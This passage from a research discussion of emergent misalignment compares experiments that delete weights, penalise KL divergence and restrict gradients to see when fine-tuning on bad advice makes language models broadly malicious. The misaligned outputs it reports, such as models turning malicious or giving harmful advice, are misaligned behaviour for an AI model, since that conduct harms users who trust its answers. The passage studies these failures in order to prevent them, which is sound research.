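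The data therefore support the claim that emergent misalignment from bad advice depends partly on a small set of weights, mostly different from those behind harmful compliance. This is a narrower claim than the conference abstracts suggest. It agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that a model trained to accept harmful requests rarely became malicious, while the insecure-code model mostly kept refusing them. The deletion experiments did not include insecure code, because training on it causes emergent misalignment in these model families only in versions built for coding. It would also help to run the reverse test, deleting the bad-advice weights and counting how often the model complies with harmful requests.

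Other work has also found that a model can learn to give bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) produced this narrow behaviour by adding a KL-divergence penalty during training. Models otherwise tend to learn broad misalignment, and deleting weights before training may make it harder for them to do so.

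Removing the persona subspace from the activations had prevented emergent misalignment, but when Nadaf removed it from the weight gradients, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned. Both results are compatible with an explanation in terms of weights, because restricting the gradients limits only how training can change the weights, and training can still use everything already in the model. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that existed before the training began. If emergent misalignment draws on something already in the model, deleting part of it should work better than restricting the changes that training makes.
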